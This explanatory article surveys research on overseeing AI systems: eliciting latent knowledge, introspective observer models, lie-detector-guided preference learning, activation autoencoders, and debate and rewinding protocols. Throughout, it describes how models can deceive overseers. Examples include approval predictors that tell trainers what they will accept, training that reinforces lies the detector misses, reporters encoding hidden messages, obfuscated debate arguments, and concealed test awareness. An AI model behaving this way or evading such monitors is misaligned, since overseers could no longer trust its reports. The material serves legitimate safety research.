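A specialist's "no" is an observation about the case, unlike agreement between answers, so a false answer can't pass this check just by being coherent. But the method needs a list of options that includes the right one, and someone who can reliably exclude each of the others. Yin and colleagues suggest that some open problems can take this form, such as finding a software fault when the engineers for each component can say whether the fault is theirs. Writing a research plan or an essay doesn't fit the method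 because there is no such list of options.

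## Can a model be trained to report what only it knows?

Answers can agree with each other and still be false, so some researchers have tried to train models to report what they represent internally. But nobody can compare such a report directly with what the model represents. A model may therefore learn to say what its trainers would believe instead, which looks the same as honesty wherever the trainers' beliefs are right.

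### A camera in a vault

The standard example comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety organisation. In the example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The system contains a predictor, a model that takes the footage so far from a camera in the vault and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the diamond looks safe in the predicted footage, and the system learns to choose actions that lead to footage they like.

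Trainers can check a model's answer to "What will the camera show?" by waiting for the footage. But they can't use it to check the answer to "Is the diamond still in the vault?", because the footage looks the same whether the diamond is safe or someone has put a picture of it in front of the lens. More cameras make tampering harder, but a system that searches through enough plans may find a way to fake the footage from all of them.

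If the predictor correctly forecasts footage from a camera that someone has tampered with, its internal calculations probably reflect the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a reporter, a component that reads those calculations and answers questions in words. Developers could train the reporter on simple situations, where they are sure what happened, and hope that it also answers correctly in complicated ones. Researchers call the problem of getting a model to report what it knows eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK.

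### Why training may not favour honesty

Christiano had already explained in 2020 how this could fail:

1. A model that predicts checkable facts well probably also represents some uncheckable ones, because the uncheckable facts help to cause the checkable ones.
2. The model needs an addition to put those facts into words, and trainers have to score that addition's answers.
3. The score can depend only on what trainers can observe. They can reward correct answers where they are able to check, and plausible, consistent answers elsewhere.
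4. The score is therefore a checkable fact too, so a model that is good at predicting checkable facts can learn to predict it.
5. Two different additions can now do well in training. An honest reporter states the model's own best estimate of the truth, while an approval predictor gives whichever answer it expects to score highest.

The table shows how each would answer the question "Is the diamond still in the vault?"

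| What happened | What the trainer believes | Honest reporter | Approval predictor | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tampering, diamond safe | Safe | Yes | Yes | Equal |
| Obvious tampering, diamond stolen | Stolen | No | No | Equal |
| Hidden tampering, diamond stolen | Safe | No | Yes | Approval predictor |
| No tampering, but a camera fault looks like it; diamond safe | Stolen | Yes | No | Approval predictor |

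Suppose trainers label 10,000 cases and make predictable mistakes in 100 of them. A perfectly informed honest reporter matches 9,900 labels, and a perfect approval predictor matches all 10,000. If the trainers leave out every case they might get wrong, both match every label, so training for a higher score does not favor the honest reporter.

The approval predictor may also be simpler to add. A model that can already predict what people will say only has to replace each question with "Which answer would the trainer accept?" An honest reporter needs a way to translate the model's internal numbers into words.

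A predictor that has learned only about vaults would first have to learn how its trainers reason, which could be harder than translating. But Christiano and colleagues point out that there is a fixed amount to learn about human reasoning, while translation can become more complex as the predictor grows. If the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, a reporter can find the diamond by searching those points. If it represents the room as atoms or physical fields, the reporter needs a much longer procedure to recognise a diamond. The predictor might even have no internal equivalent of "diamond", which ARC calls ontology mismatch.

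### Could better labels separate the two?

Trainers could try to collect cases that an approval predictor would get wrong. For example, one person could secretly tamper with the camera and supply the correct answer, while others watch the footage. A reporter that predicts what the watchers believe would lose points.

But a reporter could still pass by predicting what an extremely careful person would conclude after considering every known trick. It would fail only on tricks that no person understands, such as an attack that relies on unfamiliar physics, and nobody could label those cases for training.

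AI assistants could teach people more about the world so that people can label more cases. Christiano and colleagues object that explaining everything a predictor has learned might take far more computing power than training the predictor did. Biologists may face a similar problem if networks can predict how proteins fold long before anyone can explain why.

### Penalising the approval predictor

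Since better labels may not be enough, researchers have looked for penalties that would make training favour the honest reporter even when another reporter scores equally well. ARC wants a method that works in the worst case, so it rejects any proposal that fails in some conceivable situation. Its counterexamples show that a method is not guaranteed to work, but the method may still work in practice.

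One idea is to penalise wasted computation. An approval predictor that first works out the truth and then decides what to say seems to do more work than an honest reporter, which can stop after the first step. A reader of Christiano's 2020 post doubted that the difference was large, because an honest reporter must also decide which true things to say and how precisely to say them. An approval predictor also may not need to work out the truth. If the underlying model has 10 trillion internal variables, translating them honestly could take longer than predicting what a person would think of the footage.

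Another version penalizes the reporter for how much of the predictor's calculation it uses. Suppose a thief hides the theft of the diamond from the camera with a fake picture that later rips. An honest reporter can answer as soon as the calculation reaches the theft, while an approval predictor must wait to find out whether the rip will show on camera. But a more careful thief might permanently disable the camera before deciding whether to steal anything. The calculation then determines what people will believe before it determines whether the diamond will stay, so the approval predictor can answer sooner.

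Christiano also suggested strengthening a model gradually and using each version to help check the next. A weak model understands its trainers too poorly to predict their approval well, so honesty may be its best strategy. That advantage disappears once a version understands its trainers well enough. Christiano found this approach more hopeful than some alternatives but did not know how to make it work.

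In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new proposals. It received 197 entries and awarded $274,000 in total. *ELK prize results* describes the main kinds of proposal. One winning proposal applied continuity to situations instead of models. In its example, a thief raises a fake picture in front of the camera in one second, then in half a second, then in a quarter, until the picture goes up between two frames. An honest reporter says every time that the diamond is gone. An approval predictor suddenly changes its answer when the movement becomes invisible, so trainers could penalise sudden changes. The counterexample is a predictor that stores its description of the world as sentences. Inserting "not" barely changes what is stored but reverses its meaning, so an honest reporter's answers would also change suddenly.

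Consistency checks compare a reporter's answers across many situations. If it reports tampering only when people could have noticed it, that is suspicious. But a reporter could learn to give false answers that look consistent to people, and this might not take more work for a larger predictor.

Some contestants added another model, which would use the reporter's answers for a task such as guessing the predictor's internal numbers. Honest answers should help because they contain real information. But the reporter could also hide information in its choice of words, using "the diamond is there" and "there is the diamond" as a private code. Trainers can remove these variations, but the reporter could still encode information in its answers to questions that people can't check.

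The remaining idea is to inspect the model's internals. Trainers could let the reporter use only a small part of the predictor, chosen to contain the fact but not the predicted footage. This fails if the predictor has no fixed place for each fact. Trainers could also search the reporter for signs that it is simulating a person, but such a simulation can be very hard to recognise. Existing tools give only limited help. Google DeepMind's interpretability team explains in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it has moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks.

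### What the theory can now prove

ARC's report was optimistic. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that some solution works even in the worst case, and ARC expected significant progress by the end of 2022. The problem is still open, but Friedl, Ward and colleagues proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) that a broad class of methods cannot guarantee honesty.

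They distinguish honesty from truth. Suppose a weather model has no sunshine sensor and must infer whether the sun is shining from temperature and rainfall. Its answer is truthful if it matches the weather, and honest if it matches the model's own best guess. Formally, let $Y$ be the fact in question, $o$ what the model observes and $\Pr_A$ its own probabilities. An answer $y$ is honest if, for every alternative $\hat y$,

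$$\Pr_A(Y = y \mid o) \ge \Pr_A(Y = \hat y \mid o)$$

Trainers can't reward this directly because they can't observe $\Pr_A$. They can reward only answers that match their own best guess. Friedl and colleagues call a model "robustly capable" if it always finds the best strategy for its goal, however conditions change. They prove two results about such models:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a model can learn to predict, every robustly capable model becomes an approval predictor.
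- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an approval predictor. This holds for any method that has no preference among robustly capable models.

Suppose an engineer correctly labels thousands of programs as working or faulty. A model trained on these labels could learn either to detect faults or to predict what the engineer would say. Its answers would differ only for programs with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

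The second result shows that training may produce an approval predictor, but not how often this happens. In practice, training is more likely to produce some models than others that are equally successful, and nobody knows whether this makes honest models more likely. The proof also assumes that the model and its developers use the same variables to describe the world, so it doesn't cover ontology mismatch. Nor does it rule out methods that use a model's internals as well as its answers, and Friedl and colleagues suggest that interpretability tools could provide feedback based on those internals.

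### Training a model to observe itself

Researchers can study some of these questions by creating facts about a model's interior. They can hide an instruction that changes the model's behaviour, change its input, or alter its activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text). They then know the correct answer to at least one question about what is happening inside the model.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes an attempt to train self-knowledge in this way. It cites earlier work by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic in which models could report concepts Lindsey had injected into their activations. For the new experiment, researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a second role, the observer, which answers questions about the assistant. Both roles use the same weights, so the observer has access to the calculations behind the assistant's replies. The assistant can't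 see the observer's answers.

In the first stage of training, the observer learned from two kinds of questions. For the first kind, it had to predict how the assistant would answer a prompt. The researchers sampled five replies to the prompt, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote questions and answers about what they had in common. The second kind was about a trait the researchers had planted in the assistant. For example, they told the assistant to talk like a pirate, then hid this instruction from the observer and asked the observer about the reply.

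A second stage used reinforcement learning. The observer had to estimate how likely the assistant was to show a certain behaviour if someone edited the prompt, and its reward was based on the Brier score. It also had to pick the correct description of a future reply from a list whose wrong options came from other models' replies. In both stages, additional training kept the assistant's behaviour close to the original.

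The researchers then tested the observer on behaviour that its training had not covered:

- changing an ethical judgement to suit the user (1,500 cases)
- changing the answer to a harmless science question because the context seemed dangerous (146)
- proposing to cheat on a programming task (40)
- claiming to have run code or to be human (400)
- letting unrelated values influence a numerical estimate (262)

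They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random case with the behaviour above a random case without it. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Same training, but the assistant answers about itself | 0.877 |
| Training the assistant to be honest in general | 0.864 |
| A more capable model that reads the conversation | 0.828 |
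| Activation oracle, a model that answers questions about activations | 0.796 |
| Asking the untrained assistant | 0.776 |

These figures come from answers given without reasoning. When the observer reasoned first, it scored 0.823, about the same as the larger model GLM-5.3, which scored 0.822 by reasoning about the conversation alone. These scores may be lower partly because each model had to state a percentage, which is less precise than the probabilities used for the table. Even so, it is unclear whether the observer has an advantage over a strong outside reader that reasons before answering.

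To test whether the observer benefits from access to the assistant's calculations, the researchers trained two larger models on the same data about Qwen. These scored only 0.684 and 0.647. The researchers take this as evidence of privileged access, the idea that a model can learn things about itself that an outsider cannot. The evidence is weaker than the gap suggests, because both models also scored well below the outside monitor in the table, which had no such training. They may have been poor monitors for other reasons.

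Training the observer also made the original assistant easier to question. The researchers put the same questions to the retrained assistant, and its score rose from 0.776 to 0.892. They could not tell whether the assistant had learned to report on itself or had changed its behaviour to something easier to detect.

The test results show that learning about pirates and edited prompts can help a model report other behaviour, such as flattery or cheating. But researchers could check all of these behaviours by reading the conversation or by running the assistant again with a different prompt. They can rerun a model from the same moment as often as they like, which they can't do with Alice, so many of the model's counterfactuals are accessible. The experiment therefore shows transfer from some accessible facts to others. If the assistant had a goal that had never affected its replies, researchers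 would have no label to compare with the observer's answer.

The observer could also have succeeded without introspection. Its reward depended on predicting behaviour, so it may have learned to model the assistant as another model might model Alice. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest testing it by changing internal states directly. They also advise against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, because the assistant might learn to behave in ways the observer misses.

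### Lie detectors in training

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski et al., 2026), from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, examines what happens when a detector does influence training, using a method called SOLiD. The detector is a probe that scores a model's activations for deception. Responses with high scores go to a trusted but expensive judge, and the rest go to a cheap judge that can be fooled by lies. Developers then use the judges' preferences for RLHF.

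Whether this produces honesty depends largely on how many lies the detector catches. As a hypothetical example, suppose an undetected lie gets a reward of 1, a detected lie gets −1 and an honest answer gets 0. If the detector catches a certain kind of lie with probability $t$, that kind has an average reward of

$$(1 - t) - t = 1 - 2t$$

Suppose a lie earns a reward of −1 when the detector catches it and 1 when it doesn't. A kind of lie that the detector catches 90% of the time earns −0.8 on average, so training discourages it. But if the detector catches another kind only 30% of the time, the average is 0.4. Training would then eliminate most lies while reinforcing the ones the detector usually misses, much as it reinforces behavior that exploits errors in other verifiers.

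*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025), which introduced SOLiD, found that models lied more when the detector caught fewer lies during training. Hollinsworth and colleagues repeated the method with Llama models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models from 0.6 billion to 32 billion. When the detector caught at least 80% of lies in the training data, larger models ended up with less undetected deception.

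With a detector that caught 99% of lies in this data, undetected deception was 34% in the smallest Llama model and 14% in the largest. Both rates are far above the 1% of lies the detector originally missed, so it must have missed the trained models' lies much more often. Larger models seem to do better because their activations separate lies from honest answers more clearly. SOLiD should also make evasion harder because it uses the detector only for labelling and penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour.

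The lies came from DolusChat, a dataset of 65,000 examples described in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*. Each example contains background facts, a user's question, a truthful response, and a deceptive one. To test whether a detector could learn from other lies, Hollinsworth and colleagues trained some detectors on two different datasets, MASK and TrueFalseFacts. They then adjusted each detector to catch 90% of the lies in DolusChat and measured how many honest responses it wrongly flagged.

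| Data used to train the detector | Llama, 70 billion parameters | Qwen, 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DolusChat | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| The other datasets | 3.7% to 14% | 43% to 67% |

The detectors trained on other datasets allowed no more undetected deception, but the Qwen ones flagged so many honest responses that reviewing them all would be impractical. One version of SOLiD skips this review and rejects every flagged response. It worked about as well as the original when false alarms were rare, but with a detector that flagged two thirds of honest responses, it would mostly punish honesty.

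A similar problem arose when the detector was trained on lies written by other models and then applied to the model's own responses. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it could flag more than half of the truthful responses as lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore advise developers to train the detector on data that matches the responses it will classify.

These results are a reason not to assume that a detector that works on planted lies will work on others. Even the transfer test used labelled lies from DolusChat to adjust each detector to catch 90% of them. Developers without such labels could not know how many lies they were missing. Anyone who reads a DolusChat conversation can also identify the lie by comparing the response with the background facts, and a monitor that reads the text identifies lies better than the detector does. The experiment did not include lies about things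 that only the model represents, which might look different in its activations.

### Turning internal activity into text

The observer and the lie detector both learn from labelled examples. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) avoid labels in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* by training two copies of a language model together. One copy describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the higher the reward.

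This method replaces an inaccessible target with an accessible one. Nobody has the correct description of an activation, but a computer can measure how well the rebuilt numbers match the originals. The method closely resembles a proposal from ARC's contest, which was to reward a reporter when another model could use its answers to guess a predictor's internal numbers. The same counterexample therefore applies. The two copies could develop a private code, in which a description carries the right information but means something else to a human reader.

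Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or understandable. But in their tests on three Claude models, the descriptions became more informative during training. For example, they revealed a user's occupation when the model could infer it from the conversation.

The method also helped AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model without access to its training data. Researchers had planted the misalignment, so they could check the agents' conclusions. They also used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model apparently believed it was being tested but did not say so. Nobody had planted that belief, but other interpretability methods and changes to the prompts supported the finding, so it is better evidence about unplanted facts than success on planted ones alone. However,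 these checks are indirect and can't confirm every detail of a description. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* warns that models which translate activations into words are prone to making things up.

In Lindsey (2026), *Interpretability team priorities update*, Anthropic's interpretability team reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. Lindsey explains that written reasoning is therefore less informative, which makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect a model's activations directly. The team has shifted its focus from fully explaining neural networks to safety work that could be useful within 18 months. It also helps to investigate incidents such as cyberattacks by AI systems on real people and computers. These investigations often depend on what a model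 was "thinking" when it acted. Nobody planted those thoughts, so the investigators have no known answer to check their conclusions against.

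## Can debate and decomposition make a claim checkable?

People can often check part of an answer when they can't check the whole. A judge can read a passage and see whether it says what a debater claims, but may not have time to check a conclusion about the whole archive it comes from. Scalable oversight is an attempt to settle the large question by answering a few small ones. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes Bowman and colleagues, who define the problem as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task needs.

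The two best-known methods are amplification, in which a person answers a hard question with help from copies of a model, and debate, in which two models argue in front of a judge. Both can make more facts accessible, but only under conditions that are hard to confirm in practice. Neither helps when people can't check the answers to even the smallest questions.

### Building a large answer from small ones

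Suppose a haulage company's archive has 65,536 lines, each recording when a delivery was due and when it arrived. Someone wants to know how many deliveries were late but can't read every line. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a method called iterated amplification, which would train a model to answer such a question as follows:

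1. A person takes a question and splits it into smaller ones, such as how many deliveries were late in each half of the archive.
2. Copies of the current model answer the smaller questions.
3. The person combines their answers, here by adding two numbers.
4. The model learns to give the combined answer directly.
5. The process repeats with the improved model.

The model starts by answering at random, so at first the person can answer well only the questions that need no help, such as whether a single delivery was late. Once the model has learned to answer these, the person can use it to count late deliveries in two lines, then four, then eight. Sixteen doublings cover the archive, and nobody has to supply the correct total. To save the person's time, a second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers.

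Christiano and colleagues tried this on five artificial tasks, such as finding the shortest route between two points in a network of 64 points. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on correct answers, using about twice as much computation per question. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a hand-written program split the questions, so, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment doesn't show whether people can split up interesting real questions.

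Amplification trains the model to predict what a person with helpers would conclude. If the person never thinks to ask about something important, the answer will leave it out, and nobody has a reason to point this out. Debate adds an opponent who has a reason to point out such omissions.

### A debate that ends on one line

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, describe the basic game:

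1. Two models see a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements.
3. A judge reads the exchange and decides who gave the most true and useful information.
4. The winner gets a reward and the loser an equal penalty.

Suppose 4,211 deliveries in the archive were late, but model A answers 4,210. Model B has also counted them and got 4,211. At each step, A must give separate counts for the two halves of the disputed lines, and B identifies which count is wrong.

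| Step | Disputed lines | A's counts for the two halves | B disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 65,536 | 2,088 + 2,122 | the second half |
| 2 | 32,769 to 65,536 | 1,050 + 1,072 | the first half |
| 3 | 32,769 to 49,152 | 517 + 533 | the second half |
| … | … | … | … |
| 16 | 41,007 and 41,008 | 0 + 0 | line 41,007 |

The judge then reads line 41,007, which shows that the delivery was due on 3 March and arrived on 5 March, so A loses. The judge has checked sixteen additions and read one line. If A had given the correct total and correct counts, B would have had to dispute a correct count at every step, and the last line would have confirmed A's count.

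Narrowing a dispute in this way can also work for arguments that aren't about numbers. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which one model writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns a wrong value. The dispute narrows to one step of that function, then to a library it uses, and finally to which version of the library is installed. The judge can look up the version without understanding the rest of the code.

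Developers need to run debates only during training. Afterwards they can use the model's opening answer, since training rewarded answers that withstood an opponent's objections. They can also train a reward model to predict the judge's verdicts, so people need to judge only some of the debates.

All this depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The debaters must also be unable to forge the evidence they reveal. Even then, the debate settles only what the archive records, so the judge will read a false date if the driver wrote one down.

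### What DEBATE = PSPACE means

Irving and colleagues support their claim with a theorem about an idealised debate in which the judge is an algorithm $H$ that runs in polynomial time. This means that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Without debaters, such an algorithm can answer the questions in the class P. If one model suggests a solution for it to check, the algorithm can answer the questions in the larger class NP, which includes puzzles that are hard to solve but whose solutions are easy to check.

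A second model can object to the suggestion, the first can answer the objection, and so on. The first model wins if it has a statement $x_0$ such that, whatever the opponent replies ($x_1$), it has a further statement $x_2$, and so on until the judge accepts:

$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2 \cdots H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots)$$

Here $q$ is the question, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle exactly the questions in PSPACE, which are those a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponentially many steps. One example is whether the first player can force a win in Go with a limit on the number of moves. A beginner couldn't work this out, but could watch two perfect players finish a game and count the score.

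The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, however much computation that takes, and that the judge applies the algorithm without error. Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. The result shows that a weak judge need not limit what debate can settle. It doesn't establish whether people are good enough judges or whether training would find the best strategy.

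### Flaws that nobody can find

Model B won the debate about late deliveries because it could identify the line A had miscounted. Suppose instead that A claims every delivery in the archive took place. Both models can infer from the company's bank records that one of them didn't, but the false line looks like all the others, and the judge can expose it only by phoning the right customer. At each of sixteen steps, B has to guess which half of the remaining lines contains the false one, so it has a 1 in 65,536 chance of ending on the right line. If it ends on any other line, the judge phones a customer who did get a delivery, and A wins.

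B could point to the bank records, but A could reply that they must contain a mistake, although it can't say where. The judge would then have two long arguments, with each debater saying that the other's argument contains an error but unable to find it.

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano call this the problem of obfuscated arguments, which they came across when they had people debate physics questions in front of human judges. Their simplest example is a huge number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test can show that the number has factors without revealing what they are. A dishonest debater can claim that it has no prime factor below some value and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could always tell which claim was false would be able to factor the number.

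People could also build such arguments deliberately. A dishonest debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if their answer is wrong. They argue that the claim is true and supports their answer, then defend that claim the same way, with another supporting claim. After many repetitions, they are either defending something true or have assumed many falsehoods, and nobody knows which of their claims are false.

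Honest arguments can look much the same, because an expert often can't explain an intuition to a layperson except through a long chain of steps. One honest argument already contained about 30 claims when Barnes and Christiano had expanded less than half of its tree. Judges often had to be at least 99% confident in a single claim to favour the honest side, and Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably unreasonable.

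They had solved several other problems by changing the rules. For example, a debater could exploit an ambiguous statement by deciding later what it had meant. The new rules saved a copy of the debater at each statement, and the opponent could question this copy, which hadn't seen the rest of the debate. They found no rule change that solved obfuscation. They concluded that if debaters have limited computing power, people can trust only conclusions that the debaters could verify with that power. In the theoretical model, this reduces the reach of debate from PSPACE to MA, a class in which an efficient checker that may use random choices can verify a written proof.

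### Two replies to obfuscation

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which an honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest one that uses exponentially many. The protocols also cover AI systems that make random choices. In the original debate game, a dishonest debater could choose the random events so that every step looked plausible but the outcome was extremely unlikely.

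These protocols avoid obfuscation by making the debaters write out the entire argument in a form people could check, instead of splitting claims into smaller ones as they go. In the programming example, the model would have to document how and why every piece of its code works. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, such an argument can be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own computation was short.

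Prover-estimator debate, proposed in 2025, still splits claims but no longer requires anyone to locate the flaw. One model, the prover, divides its claim into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, gives each one a probability. The prover then picks one of the smaller claims and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The models repeat this on the chosen claim until they reach a question that a person can answer.

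Suppose A divides the archive into ten batches and claims that every delivery in each batch took place. B knows that one batch contains the false delivery but not which one. B therefore gives each claim a 90% chance of being true and adds that exactly one is false, which implies that A's overall claim is false. A can challenge one of the 90% estimates as too low. If A doesn't know where the false delivery is either, it gains 0.1 in nine cases out of ten and loses 0.9 in the tenth. Its average gain is zero, and B wins without finding the false delivery.

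This makes the game harder for an honest prover. Suppose ten claims are all true and the conclusion needs every one. A dishonest estimator could give each claim a 95% chance and say that no two would be false together, which gives the conclusion a 50% chance. The prover can show that any one of the claims is true, but this exposes an error of only 5 percentage points, even though the estimate for the conclusion was wrong by 50.

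The protocol compensates by multiplying the reward by a constant ρ at each deeper level. This works if the argument is ρ-stable. If each smaller answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must then change with a probability of no more than

$$\rho\,\varepsilon$$

The ten-claim argument has a ρ of 10. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies found effective. A quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. In general, arguments that combine many pieces of evidence are more stable than chains of reasoning that fail if any one step is wrong.

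Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest prover wins if its argument is stable and it can answer every smaller question. They also proved that an honest estimator with computing power comparable to a dishonest prover's wins against that prover on average, even if the prover's argument is unstable and its flaw is hidden. If a true claim has no stable argument, the protocol rejects it. The errors should therefore be mostly false negatives, which are usually less dangerous in training than false positives.

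The guarantees can still require a lot of computation. With $d$ levels of splitting, the honest prover's average reward may be as low as $1/\rho^{d+1}$. With five levels, that is 1/4,096 if ρ is 4 and one millionth if ρ is 10. The smaller this reward is, the more precise the estimator's probabilities must be, and the computation needed grows with the square of the precision. The computation also scales with $2^{3q}$ for $q$ claims at each level, which is 512 for three claims and more than a billion for ten.

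An earlier version of the theorem was wrong because it defined stability with conditional probabilities. Three of the coauthors found the error, and the July 2026 version corrects it. It is still hard to tell whether a real argument is stable enough.

### Asking one model the same question twice

Debate also assumes that one of the two models will argue for the truth. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, point out that this may not be realistic and show how a judge could check a single untrusted model instead. Their approach can't work for every question, because the judge has to check every small answer if the conclusion depends on all of them being right. Their main method therefore requires a robust conclusion, one that stays the same even if a small share ε of the answers is wrong.

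Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, made this cheaper by using something people can do with an AI model but not with a human witness. They save the model's state and restore it later, so the model has no memory of what they asked in between. Their protocol works roughly like this:

1. The model works out the conclusion and fixes a record of all the small questions and answers it used.
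2. The verifier, a program acting for the judge, uses mathematical checks to confirm that these answers lead to the conclusion.
3. The verifier picks some of the small questions at random and asks the model what it recorded for them. It restores the saved state before each request, so the model can't adapt its record to earlier requests.
4. The judge answers the same small questions. If any answer differs from the record, the verifier rejects the conclusion.

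If the conclusion is false, robustness means that more than a share ε of the recorded answers must be wrong. The chance that $t$ random checks miss all of them is at most

$$(1-\varepsilon)^t$$

In the archive, 6.4% of deliveries were late. To support the false claim that at least 10% were late, a model would have to misreport 2,343 lines, or 3.6% of the total, and a judge who read 83 random lines would have a 95% chance of catching at least one of them. The exact count of 4,211 late deliveries is harder to check. A single misreported line can make it wrong, so a judge would have to read the whole archive to confirm it. In a debate, an honest opponent who knew where to look could settle the question by pointing to one line.

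Guan and colleagues used a neural network as the judge in their experiment. It had to recognise a handwritten digit from six visible pixels, and it was right for 59.4% of random selections. Each small question was whether the network classified one selection as, say, a 7, and the conclusion to be checked was that it classified most selections as a 7. The largest computation contained 67 million of these questions, but the verifier needed only about 80 of the judge's answers to reduce the chance of accepting a false conclusion to one in a trillion. If each answer took a person a minute, the work would take about 80 minutes instead of 128 years.

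The real savings in human judgement are unknown because no people took part. The researchers chose 50 images for which the conclusion was robust. They acknowledge that a judge could estimate a simple majority well from about as many random selections, without a model or protocol. The method should be more useful when later questions depend on earlier answers, but this experiment didn't include such questions. The method fails if the model can save information somewhere that the verifier doesn't restore.

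| Method | Needs an honest model? | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Debate (2018) | Yes, one of two | The honest model can find the flaw |
| Doubly efficient debate (2023) | Yes, one of two | The models can write out the whole argument |
| Prover-estimator debate (2025) | Yes, one of two | A true claim has a stable argument, and the prover can answer every part |
| Rewinding (2026) | No | The conclusion survives a share of wrong answers |

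### How researchers test these methods

Researchers test debate on questions with known answers so that they can check whether it leads the judge to the right one. They keep the answers from the judge, and may also hide the source text or choose a judge who lacks the necessary expertise. Testing with a non-expert judge is called sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between the judge's and that of the experts who supply the answers.

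Irving and colleagues ran the first such experiment on debate, and their judge was the same kind of digit-recognising network. Both debaters could see the whole image. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. The table shows how often the judge was right.

| Pixels revealed | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, liar can change its claim | Debate, liar must commit to one digit |
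|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Committing to one digit made lying much harder, even though the honest debater had to beat all nine lies to count as the winner. Successful lies mostly claimed the digit was an 8 or a 9. The debaters could reveal only bright pixels, so the honest debater couldn't refute an 8 by showing a dark pixel where an 8 would have a bright one. Debate can fail when the rules prevent a debater from showing the decisive evidence.

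The debaters in this experiment searched for good moves and didn't learn from the judge's verdicts, so the experiment tested whether honest debaters win but not whether training makes debaters honest. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) reports that Kovařík later used debate to train an image classifier. Researchers have since tested debate on language tasks, usually with language models as both debaters and judges. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that several experiments, including some by Khan and colleagues in 2024, gave "some positive signs" of more accurate judgements on standard datasets.

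Training responds to the difference between the rewards for honest and dishonest debaters, much as RLVR responds to the difference between a verifier's true and false positive rates. A judge's accuracy therefore doesn't settle whether debate would make a good reward. For this reason, researchers at MATS, an AI safety fellowship programme, proposed a benchmark that measures how much a method favours telling the truth over deceiving the judge. They argue that the results of earlier debate experiments don't generalise to other oversight methods.

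Irving and colleagues worried that human judges assess an argument partly by whether they already believe its conclusion. They suggested using majority votes, training judges and selecting people who judge well. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) argues that biases do undermine debate. In its set-up, a model writes each debater's turn from two plans, one that fixes the evidence and conclusion and another that sets the style. If the verdict changes when only the style plan changes, the difference would come from the presentation rather than the facts.

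Success in a sandwiching experiment may not carry over to models that know more than any expert. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues try to extrapolate to such models by treating oversight as a game between unequal players. They give both sides Elo scores, the ratings used in chess, and model how these change with general ability. On the usual chess scale, a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about 9% of the available points.

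*Synthetic Scalable Oversight*, published in July 2026, proposes testing oversight methods in artificial worlds of any size. Each world is a random network of claims, whose links show how strongly one claim supports another. Very small models learn to act in it. They can't use language, but they take so little compute to train that an automated search can go through thousands of possible rules for rewarding them.

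So far the project has results only for cooperation between simulated mathematicians, using models with fewer than 10,000 parameters. A search of about 4,000 sets of rules found one that led to more proofs of the target theorems than shared rewards, a prediction market or a bounty for every proof. The researchers have described similar simulated worlds for debate but have not reported results from them. In the simplest debate design, the correct answer is whatever the judge would conclude after hearing every possible argument. If the judge has a bias that no argument can correct, the biased conclusion would count as the truth.

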